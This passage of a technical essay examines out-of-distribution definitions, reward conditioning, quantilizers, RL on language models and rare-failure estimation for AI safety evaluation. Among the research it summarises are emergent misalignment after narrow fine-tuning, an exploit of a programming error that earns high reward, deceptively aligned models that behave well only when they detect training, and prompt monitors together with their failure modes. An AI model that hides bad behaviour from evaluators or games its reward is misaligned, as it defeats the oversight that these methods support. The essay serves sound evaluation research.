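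In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used distances measured inside the original model, before any fine-tuning, to predict where the effect would spread. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the model's internal activity was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. The mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, against −0.07 for the original models. Changing only the format of the training examples, from advice to code or from code to advice, reduced the broad effect by 52.5% on average.

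This supports measuring coverage by learned features and suggests treating it as a matter of degree. Far from the new data, a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its earlier behaviour, whereas a model trained only on failed runs has no earlier behaviour to keep for X. But the correlations are for the layer where they were strongest, and Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out differences between single prompts. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding random tokens to the end of a prompt, which could greatly change how harmful the answers were.

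Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. One account is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and that bad examples shift it towards a malicious one. Nadaf tested this by finding, before any fine-tuning, a few directions in a model's internal activity that separated a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But Nadaf's intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it doesn't show that the blocked directions carry only the broad effect. Li and colleagues object that if fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil persona, the model should behave like one prompted to be evil. In their tests, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data after fine-tuning,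 but had no consistent relation to that distance when the model was prompted to be evil.

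## Whether conditioning on high reward can reach that region

The example came from a disagreement about whether conditioning a learned model on a high reward could reach D1. If that worked, the model would produce winning runs on request, even though no training run had won.

### Conditioning as optimization

With the source itself, the idea works, and a single draw achieves what would take about 10^100 draws of ordinary random play.

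Conditioning on high reward differs slightly from searching for the highest reward. Of all the distributions P that contain only winning runs, the conditioned one has the smallest divergence KL(P‖D), about 230 nats, so it changes random play only as much as winning requires. Suppose the game has a billion equally likely ways to win with a reward of 30, and one more, just as likely, that exploits a programming error for a reward of 1,000. Conditioning on a reward above 7 produces the exploit about once in a billion draws, while a search for the maximum produces it every time. Conditioning on a reward above 500 also produces it every time, so the difference shrinks as the condition gets stricter.

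The first commenter had conceded that random sampling would never teach a model the high-reward part of D. The second suggested that they were separating theory from practice at different points. The first commenter assumes in theory that the model has already learned D, while the second counts the learning as part of the theory. On the second commenter's view, a proof that samples from Q resemble samples from D does not guarantee that they still resemble each other when conditioned on an exponentially unlikely event.

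A bound makes the second commenter's point precise. The *total variation distance* between D and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Call it δ. Let A be the condition, such as a reward above 7, and B any other event. Then

D(B | A) − Q(B | A) = [D(A and B) − Q(A and B)] / D(A) + Q(B | A) × [Q(A) − D(A)] / D(A).

Neither square bracket can exceed δ in size, and Q(B | A) is at most 1, so the two conditional probabilities differ by at most 2δ / D(A). With δ = 0.001 and D(A) = 0.01, that is 0.2. (A finer argument removes the factor of 2, but the remaining 0.1 can really occur. If B always happens under D when A does, and Q moves a probability of 0.001 from B to other outcomes in A, then D(B | A) is 1 and Q(B | A) is 0.9.)

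A δ of 0.001 is realistic, since the model that treats presses as independent is about that far from D after a million runs. But with D(A) = 10^-100, the bound becomes 2 × 10^97, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To bring the bound back to 0.2, δ would have to be 10^-101. Even the filtered source, which can't be distinguished from D with any realistic sample, is 10^-100 away, and it contains no winning runs to condition on.

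The bound describes the worst case, and a model whose form happens to suit the source can do much better. But a model could also do badly. Suppose Q gives winning runs exactly the right probability, but also gives a total probability of 10^-9 to failed runs with a false reward of 30 attached. Over a million samples, that mistake adds only about 0.001 nats to Q's total log loss. If we condition Q on a reward above 7, though, only about one result in 10^91 is a real win, and the rest are failed runs with the false reward.

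### Asking a model for a high return

*Return-conditioned learning* puts the first commenter's idea into practice. The method works as follows:

1. Collect recorded runs from some player, and add up the reward in each run to get its *return*.
2. Train a model to predict every action in the recordings from the situation at the time and the return that the run eventually reached.
3. To use the model, give it the current situation and the return we want, and let it choose an action.
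4. Subtract any reward received from the requested return, and repeat until the run ends.

Decision Transformer is a version in which the situation includes the whole history of the run. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what such a model learns from unlimited data. For a situation s, an action a and a requested return g, it chooses a with probability

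β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β is the recorded player's own probability of choosing a. The method therefore favours actions that made the requested return more likely. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same reweighting to pursue several objectives at once.

On the hundred-step lock, random play picks the right first button with probability 1/10. Pressing it raises the chance of winning from 10^-100 to 10^-99, a factor of ten, so the model should choose it with probability 1/10 × 10 = 1. The same holds at every later step. So a model that had learned D perfectly would play perfectly, even though it learned from random presses.

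Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far the result can fall short of the request. With unlimited data, the shortfall in average return is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

H is the number of steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. α is the *return coverage*, the probability that the recorded player achieves the requested return from the start. ε is the largest probability, at any step, that the game departs from a fixed rule for what happens next. The lock has no chance events, so ε and the shortfall are both zero, even with α at 10^-100. But if the game departed from that rule once in a million steps, the bound would be about 10^98, far above the highest possible return of 100.

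When rewards are random, conditioning on high reward doesn't distinguish good actions from lucky ones. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Only the second action can produce a return of 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and gets an average reward of 0.01.

Limited data adds a further shortfall, even in a game without chance. The bound on this shortfall is proportional to 1/α and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of runs. A request ten times rarer therefore needs ten thousand times as many runs for the same guarantee, though Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root can be improved. The two commenters' positions match these two results quite closely, since a positive α is enough with unlimited data but a tiny one makes the finite-data guarantee worthless.

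Conditioning on high reward can fail even when every situation is common in the data. In another example from the same paper, the first choice leads to one of two routes. The better route pays 1 for each correct action, but the recorded player chooses correctly only 10% of the time. The worse route pays half as much, and there the player is correct 50% of the time. A return of 10 is then about 9,500 times as likely to come from the worse route, so a model asked for 10 takes that route. Only a return above half the number of steps requires the better route, and with 100 steps the probability of such a return is at most 10^-50. Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this problem because they learn the value of individual steps and combine steps from different runs. On the lock, they would still have no data on the later columns.

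Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the methods on a task where a moving point has to reach a goal in the middle of a plane. The training data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. In the hardest version, the reward was 1 for each step at the goal and −1 for each step in a ring around it, so a walk that reached the goal would usually have lost more in the ring than it gained. The data source could produce positive returns, but few if any appeared in the sample. Neither return-conditioned method learned to get a positive return. When the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, both did well.

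A request above the best sampled return can still succeed. Suppose a game's return is the number of times the player presses "jump", one of ten buttons, in 100 moments. If the player needs g more jumps in the n moments left, the correct probability of jumping now is g/n. The best of a million random runs has about 27 jumps. A model that learned the ratio g/n from such runs would respond to a request for 100 by jumping every time, although a random run does this with probability 10^-100, the same as X. On the lock, every sampled run has a return of zero, so the model has no pattern to extend. Two equally rare requests can therefore have very different chances of success, depending on whether the lower returns contain information about the higher ones.

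### Quantilizers and their cost bound

Conditioning on high reward could also succeed in a way that nobody wanted, like the exploit worth 1,000 points. Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a *quantilizer* to limit this risk by limiting how strongly the system selects for high-ranked outputs. It starts with a base distribution of outputs that people consider normal, ranks them, and draws at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. With q = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that the natural way to build one is to condition a generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing.

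The attraction is a bound on hidden costs, meaning any harm that the ranking leaves out. Selecting the top fraction q and rescaling can multiply the probability of an output by at most 1/q. If the cost is never negative, then

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under the base distribution) / q.

If a base output does $1 of hidden harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most $100 on average. With q at one in a million, the limit is $1 million, and at 10^-100 it is too high to be useful. The bound weakens as q shrinks because the harmful outputs might all rank near the top, where they can make up most of a smaller fraction.

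The essay is sceptical about the trade. Picking the best of about 1/q samples takes a thousand samples for 10 bits of selection and a million for 20. Winning the hundred-step lock takes 332 bits. Stricter selection also makes the model more likely to imitate an unusually capable agent, or something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when light selection is enough and the training distribution is safe, not to make generative models safer.

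Another commenter objected that the guarantee needs an upper limit on the hidden cost. Strictly, a finite average cost under the base distribution is enough, but somebody has to know that average. An output with a probability of 10^-100 and a harm of 10^102 dollars adds $100 to the average, and a million samples would almost certainly miss it. So the cost bound also depends on a region that nobody has sampled.

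### Going one stage at a time

A third commenter on the essay described how to avoid requesting extreme returns by conditioning the system on a return in the top 5% of those already seen, adding the new runs to its training data, and repeating. If each round delivered the top 5% of the round before, 77 rounds would be enough to select one run in 10^100.

The lock shows why stages help so much. If 1,000 runs each press one button, about 100 will press the right one. We then discard the others, copy the correct runs until there are 1,000 again, and have each press the next button. Repeating this for 100 stages takes about 100,000 short runs and reaches the end of the lock. The chance that every run presses a wrong button at a given stage is 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^-46. With 100 runs per stage, or 10,000 in total, the procedure would still fail only about 0.3% of the time.

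The staged search gets to column 100 with a thousandth of the presses that took a million complete runs only to about column six, because failures at one stage no longer use up effort at the next. It has two requirements:

- *Progress must be visible.* If the game reveals nothing until the hundredth press, we can't tell which runs to keep, and the search is back to odds of one in a googol.
- *Survivors must be able to continue.* We need to save the game and copy it, or replay the presses that led to the present position. A game without chance events allows replay, but many real tasks don't.

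A misleading measure of progress can be worse than having no measure. In the task with the costly ring, keeping only the highest-scoring runs at every stage would discard those that had entered the ring, which are closest to the goal.

Staging changes what the sample covers. After fifty stages, the training data can include runs halfway through the lock, and after a hundred they can include X itself. The status of X under the support definition stays the same. Staging makes the region easier to find but no closer to ordinary behaviour, and it doesn't restore the quantilizer's cost bound if we still measure against the original random play. Each 5% round can multiply the average cost by 20, so 77 rounds can multiply it by about 10^100.

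### Learning from failures alone

If progress isn't visible and no run succeeds, the failures may still contain some information. *BaNEL* (Lee, Amos and Fanti, 2025) presents a method that learns only from failed samples. It trains a second model on a batch of failures, then scores each new candidate by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the failure model. Only the candidates with the highest ratios, which least resemble past failures, go to the reward function. The method then trains the original model on these candidates and repeats the cycle.

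If the filter rejects 90% of the model's outputs but no successes, the success rate among the remaining outputs is ten times higher. The rate doesn't change if the filter rejects the same fraction of successes as of failures.

In the most extreme test, Lee and colleagues trained a model on handwritten zeros and rewarded it only for exactly reproducing one of 50,000 pictures of sixes. They calculated its initial success rate from the model's probabilities as 8 × 10^-26. The model had at most 7,500 reward evaluations and no successes to learn from, but its average success rate over five runs rose to about 10^-21, which is 13,500 times the initial rate. The median was about a tenth of that average, so a few good runs contributed much of the increase. Two older methods that reward novelty raised the rate by factors of 135 and 33. Even at 10^-21, a million samples would almost certainly contain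 no success.

In a second test, the model had to write addition problems that another model would get wrong. It initially succeeded 0.04% of the time, a much higher starting rate than in the first test. After training only on problems that the other model got wrong, its success rate averaged 11%, with a median of 5%. Some of the successful problems had zeros in front of the numbers, a pattern absent from its earlier training data. The method therefore reached a kind of input outside its sample, at least by any measure of coverage that takes leading zeros into account.

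The success rate tended to peak and then decline during training. Without any successes, it is hard to know when to stop training, and Lee and colleagues consider this a problem for every method in this setting.

BaNEL depends on failures having something in common. On a lock that reveals only the final result, a failed run rules out one sequence and gives no information about the others. After a million different failures, the chance that the next untried sequence succeeds rises from 10^-100 to 10^-100 / (1 − 10^-94), a negligible increase.

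### Can reinforcement learning take a language model past its base?

The same problem underlies a debate about language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts math or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at producing answers that the *base model* (the model before this training) could already produce.

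A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one a score, its *advantage*:

(reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

with a small constant added to the denominator so that it is never zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The question then has no effect on the reward part of the update. This is the lock again, with the model's own answers in place of random presses.

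Both sides measure a model's reach by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of counting as solved at k = 256. With a success rate of 0.1% the chance is 23%, and with 0.001% it is about 0.3%.

The sceptical case comes mainly from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better when allowed one attempt per problem, but that base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within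 256 attempts fell.

Such a fall is possible because training can concentrate a model's answers. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, so 256 attempts almost always solve both. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the second, the average single-attempt score rises from 2% to 40%, but pass@256 drops from 99% to about 51%.

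Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved. The base model produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. When the trained model's answers were made as varied as the base model's, it still scored lower at large k. Training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k across the whole range of k, which suggests that the model was limited by what it could sample rather than by what it could learn.

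*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion by counting individual questions. At the numbers of attempts tested, more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one. Part of this loss may come from the usual objective, which maximizes the average reward across answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) instead maximizes the reward of the best answer in a set, and reports that this keeps answers varied and solves more problems.

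The clearest counterexample is in *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), who took an old puzzle game about sorting robots and adapted it to a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems within 128 attempts, and ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Training on partial credit alone soon stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. But when they switched that partly trained model back to the pass-or-fail reward, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

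Partial credit made progress visible, as staged sampling requires, but it isn't always enough. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task that the base model never solved. More detailed rewards, incentives for variety and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps all failed, but adding easier examples of the task to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm. The two studies' results may differ because partial credit helps only when the steps it rewards lead towards a full solution, while easier problems give the model complete successes to learn from.

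Cai and colleagues combined staged training with help from a teacher. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, trained it on a few of the teacher's worked solutions for problems near the limit of what it could solve, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this three times with each of five models. Averaged over the models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. The effect of the ordinary method varied widely. On one set of 2025 competition problems, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the staged method did, but on the 2024 set it lowered a Llama model's score from 53.3% to 36.7%.

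Across the five models, the base versions failed on 538 problems within 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The staged method solved 226 of these. Total failures fell only to 350, so the staged method must have failed on 38 problems that the base versions had solved. Some problems would switch between solved and unsolved by luck, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 60% of sets of 256 attempts, but 226 gains against 38 losses are hard to explain by luck. The teacher's solutions, however, added information that the base model's own samples didn't contain, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found that a teacher can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

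Other recent papers also use hints or reference solutions. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives hints at the steps where a model gets stuck and gradually withdraws them. Its models beat both the base models and ordinary training at every k tested, though the lead narrowed as k grew. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that sampling 64 answers per problem instead of 16 helped, but didn't make up for the lack of guidance from reference solutions. The extra samples raise the chance of seeing a success from 15% to 47% on a problem with a 1% success rate, but make practically no difference on one like the hundred-step lock.

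The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Sun and colleagues agree that training with weaker set-ups or on easier problems mostly sharpens existing skills, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training or better exploration could do more than that. Their evidence comes largely from small open models, so it may not settle what happens with much larger ones.

The answer also depends on what "beyond the base model" means. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If a model gives every sequence some probability, every solution is in its support, and no training could take it beyond that. The debate is therefore about what a realistic number of samples can find. In Sun and colleagues' test, the model failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 problems, which is compatible with an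 average success rate of up to about 0.02%. Their training sampled 768 answers per step, so a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a correct answer about every 13 steps, and a rate of one in a million about every 1,300. A rate of 10^-100 would never have produced one, but the test before training would most likely have found no correct answers at either that rate or one in a million.

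## What each definition means for safety evaluation

A test in which every attempt fails can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from one in a googol. A safety evaluation that finds no harmful outcomes has the same limit. Evaluators run a model on many inputs, count how often it does something it shouldn't, and try to infer how it will behave once people use it.

### A second sample from the same source

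The usual check is a *held-out test*, which evaluates the model on new samples from the source of the training data. It is good at detecting a model that has merely memorised its training sample, but it is nearly useless for an input like X, because a million new random runs are as likely to miss the high-reward region as the million training runs were.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to watch recorded runs of a game and write a summary of each. A flaw makes the assistant print the player's password whenever the player beats the boss. In a held-out test on a million runs of random play, the chance that the assistant prints a password even once is 10^-94.

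The same thing can happen at less extreme odds on the six-step lock, where a million training runs may contain no wins. Held-out tests are usually smaller, and a test of 100,000 runs contains no wins 90% of the time. Many developers split a single data set at random instead of collecting a new sample. If the data set contains three wins and a fifth of the data goes into the test set, all three wins land in the test set only 0.8% of the time. A random split will therefore rarely test a model on a kind of input missing from its training data. Someone has to arrange such a test deliberately, as Nzoyem did by keeping all the high sensor readings for the test set.

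"Passed in distribution" can therefore mean different things for the same test results. Under the support definition, the assistant passed a test on draws from a distribution that contains X, and a reader could easily assume the result covers winning runs. Under the coverage definition, it passed on inputs similar to its training data, and X is not one of those inputs.

| Definition | Is X out of distribution? | What a clean test on random play supports | Further test needed |
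|---|---|---|---|
| Support of the source | No | A low average failure rate over random play, where wins have a weight of 10^-100 | Runs selected or constructed to win |
| Support of the intended source, if that is human play | No | Nothing about human play without evidence that the two sources are similar | A fresh sample of human play |
| Coverage, by situations reached | Yes | A low failure rate in situations that the sample contains | Runs that begin beyond column six |
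| Probability threshold | No | The same as for support, because the threshold accepts every run | A search for failures among accepted runs |
| Typical set | No for button sequences, yes if we group runs by reward | A low failure rate over the groups that hold almost all the probability | Runs from rare groups, under several groupings |
| A rival source that explains the point better | Yes, relative to a skilled player | A low failure rate on runs that random play explains best | Runs from the skilled player and other plausible rivals |

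An evaluator who wants to learn how the assistant handles X needs winning runs from a source other than random play, whichever definition they prefer. The label "out of distribution" is a hint that they need such runs, while "in distribution" could lead someone to skip the test.

### The rule of three

We can calculate how much a clean test proves about the source it sampled. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, we find the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

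(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 99% limit given earlier, 4.6 in a million, comes from the same calculation with 0.01 in place of 0.05.

After a million clean trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is three in a million. If the model then handles a billion requests from the same source, it could still fail about 3,000 times. An evaluator would need three billion clean trials to lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion requests, and about 58 billion to keep the chance of any failure in those requests below 5%.

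Tests of AI agents can be far smaller. In 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. That test recorded failures, but if a test of the same size had recorded none, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.5%. That limit would apply only to the average over that mix of models. A model that accounted for 20 of the 122 runs would have its own limit of about 15%.

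The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator samples a thousand answers to each of a thousand prompts, the test has a million results. But if some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the repeated answers add no information. The test then limits the share of failure-causing prompts to 3 in 1,000, not 3 in a million.

### When deployment makes a rare region common

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the source that supplied the trials. Suppose the company releases its assistant to human players, and a third of them beat the boss. The assistant then prints a password in a third of all runs, although the tests supported a limit of three in a million. That limit was calculated correctly, but it doesn't apply here because deployment changed the source.

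A small change weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. If no input becomes more than c times as likely, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c, as with the quantilizer's cost bound. With c = 100, a limit of 3 in a million becomes 3 in 10,000. Once c reaches about 333,000, the limit is 100% and therefore uninformative. Moving from random to human play gives a c of about 3 × 10^99 for winning runs.

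A more ordinary change can also lower performance. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the first.

Optimization can make a rare region common even if the users and their requests stay the same. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts. A product samples k answers to each request and shows the user the one that scores highest on some measure of quality. If harmful answers happen to score highest, the user sees one with probability

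1 − (1 − 10^-6)^k.

The rate is 0.1% when k is 1,000 and 63% when k is a million. Training the model to score well could raise it further, because training changes how often the model produces such answers.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives three reasons why an event that is very rare in training may still matter. Deployment may involve so many more inputs that the event happens anyway. The inputs may also change, perhaps because an attacker chooses them. Finally, the model may be *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when they suggest it is. In that case, the dangerous inputs would be those with convincing signs of deployment, and the developers may not know what those signs are.

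### How much probability did the sample miss?

Evaluators who can't identify the missing regions may still be able to estimate their total probability. *Good–Turing estimation*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, does this by counting the kinds of input that appear exactly once in the sample.

To see why this works, take one item out of a sample of n and check whether its kind still appears among the rest. It doesn't if that item was the only one of its kind. If we do this for every item in turn, the removed item looks new in f₁ of the n cases, where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next item will belong to an unseen kind is therefore

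f₁ / n.

In the game, we could sort a million random runs by the number of correct presses before the first mistake. On average, 900,000 runs have none, 90,000 have one, and so on down to nine runs with five. Suppose one run has six and none has more. Then f₁ = 1, and the estimated probability of seven or more correct opening presses is one in a million. The true probability is one in ten million, so the estimate is ten times too high. That is perhaps a reasonable error for an estimate that depends on a single run.

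Grouping the same million runs differently changes the estimate. If we group them by reward, they all belong to one kind, so f₁ and the estimate are both zero. If we treat every button sequence as its own kind, each one appears exactly once and the estimate is 1, meaning that almost everything is unseen. This is accurate, but no more useful than the exact-match rule. The method needs kinds that recur, and somebody has to choose a similarity measure to define them.

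*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to groups that appear in the sample but too rarely. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all groups with fewer than τ examples, where τ is the number the evaluator considers necessary. They measured it for 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. With τ = 5, it was 0.949 in both cases.

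For the hospital, this means 261 of the 275 admissions had a type of diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues call the measure a Good–Turing estimate, but they calculated these figures using each group's share of the sample as its probability. This gives a group with no examples a probability of zero, so the figures leave out the groups that Good–Turing estimation is meant to account for.

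The agreement between the two data sets is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends on how finely one divides the data. For the motion sensors, Pal and colleagues obtained 0.949 by grouping the recordings by activity, tilt and intensity of movement. If they had grouped them by activity alone, at most 11 of the 12 groups could have had fewer than five recordings, so the figure could not have exceeded 0.026.

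They also use the measure to split a model's accuracy into two parts. If B is the blind-spot mass, then

accuracy = (1 − B) × (accuracy on well-covered groups) + B × (accuracy on the rest).

Pal and colleagues argue that a model can look accurate on standard tests but be unreliable across large parts of its working conditions. Their formula limits how unreliable it can be when the test inputs come from the same source as the deployed inputs. If B is 0.95 and overall accuracy is 90%, then accuracy on the poorly covered groups must be at least (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 89.5%. Accuracy on an individual group could still be very low. But accuracy across all the poorly covered groups can be low while overall accuracy stays high only if their combined probability is small, as it is for winning runs under random play.

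### Failure rates too small to sample

If failures are too rare for direct sampling, an evaluator can sample from a different distribution in which they are common, and then correct for the change. This is called *importance sampling*. Let p be the original distribution and q the new one. Each failure x counts not as 1 but as

p(x) / q(x),

and the average over all samples from q, with successes counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under p.

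In the game, we could replace the random player with one who presses the right button 99% of the time. This player wins about 37% of runs. Each win has a weight of (0.1/0.99)^100, or about 2.7 × 10^-100, and multiplying this by 0.37 gives about 10^-100, the correct answer. A hundred runs would probably give an estimate within about 15% of it. But we could design this player only because we already knew the winning sequence.

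ARC tested several ways to proceed without such knowledge, using small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model's top prediction for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) would be a particular one, given a random input. The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as hexadecimal strings or words in capitals. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use only about as much computing as 65,000 ordinary runs of the model.

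ARC's importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely. The alternative was to study the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate. One such method split each activity pattern into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them, so that n real patterns gave n² artificial ones, some of which might produce the target. Importance sampling gave better estimates, but ARC remained more interested in extrapolation because finding a failing input can be practically impossible. For instance, no one can find an input to a secure hash function that gives a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random.

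Parulekar and Liu (2026) return to the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and point out that ARC's importance-sampling methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Before scoring the estimates, ARC had adjusted them in a way that required the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

The paper's own method combines extrapolation with staged sampling. It starts with a population of artificial activity patterns that resemble ordinary ones, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, and makes random changes to the copies. After several rounds, some patterns produce the target. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each round, so nine rounds with a tenth surviving would give one in a billion.

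The new estimates were usually closer to the truth on average than those from ARC's extrapolation method, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But the new estimates were also more scattered. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, ARC's method did better because it tended to overestimate. For a safety audit, an overestimate may be better than an underestimate.

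Both studies used artificial inputs and single tokens, which are very different from a harmful plan or conversation. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some of their activity patterns may not correspond to any possible text, and they don't regard their estimates as safety certificates. Even the reference values were imprecise for the rarest events. A one-in-a-billion event would appear only about four times in the roughly four billion samples used to measure it, which gives an uncertainty of almost 50%.

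Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, looked at whole passages. They gave a small model trained on children's stories the same opening each time, about a rhinoceros in a forest, and asked how often it would continue in language that is very hard to read. Their method multiplies the probability of each continuation by

e^(−λ × score)

and rescales. A negative λ favours hard text and a positive one favours easy text. To sample from this altered distribution, they repeatedly cut a continuation at a random place, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that produces the right proportions in the long run. They then combined samples from several values of λ and reweighted them to recover the model's original probabilities.

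Ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million continuations, hardly any of them with extreme scores. With about the same number of generated tokens, the new method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. Doubling the number of steps still changed some of the smallest probability estimates considerably, so Dorman and colleagues trust them only to about the right order of magnitude.

Some of the continuations Dorman and colleagues found consist mostly of "ru" repeated dozens of times. They consider this text out of distribution relative to the training data, yet the model assigns it a high probability. A monitor that flags only text with low probability under its own model could therefore miss it.

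These methods could measure failures that a held-out test would never find, but they need something to guide the search. Dorman and colleagues point out that if a harmful property is almost always absent, evaluators need a substitute score that rises smoothly as the text gets closer to having it. Without that score, they can't tell whether the search is making progress until it succeeds.

The estimates also apply only to the distribution that the evaluator specifies. ARC suggests testing for deceptive alignment with a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. Any sign of catastrophic behaviour in such a test would be a warning, but its rate in the test wouldn't be its rate in deployment.

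### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

A developer can try to catch unfamiliar inputs as they arrive instead of predicting how often they will arise. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called T3 that learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts. Three existing networks turn each prompt into a list of numbers. T3 then compares the prompt's nearest neighbours with those of the safe prompts and flags the prompt if the pattern is unusual. Ganguly and colleagues describe this as a test for the typical set, though comparing a prompt with nearby examples also measures coverage.

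With its threshold set to catch 95% of harmful texts, T3 wrongly flagged between 2% and 21% of safe prompts on six collections of toxic or hateful text, depending on the collection and the version of T3. This false-alarm rate was often much lower than that of existing safety classifiers, though on one collection the commercial Perspective API had fewer false alarms (14% against 17% for the better version of T3). T3 did much worse on six collections of harmful requests, with a false-alarm rate of 16% to 17% on one and between 45% and 88% on the other five.

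Harmful inputs are usually rare, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 prompts are harmful. T3 catches 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also flags about 2,000 safe prompts, so fewer than 5% of its warnings are correct. With a rate of 60%, it flags about 60,000 safe prompts.

The difference between the two groups of collections suggests that T3 may be detecting style rather than harm. The safe prompts were instructions to an assistant, while some of the toxic text came from social media, so a monitor could separate them by style alone. Harmful requests are also instructions and look much more like the safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues report a low false-alarm rate of 4.4% on one type of attack that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student, so style is probably not the whole explanation. But in another test, where the safe and harmful answers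 differed only slightly, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance.

An unfamiliar input is not necessarily harmful. X would be new to a monitor trained only on failed runs, but winning is harmless. A familiar request can also be dangerous. This kind of monitor can support a claim about coverage, under the similarity measure built into its networks, but a developer needs other evidence to connect coverage to harm.

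### Asking for help

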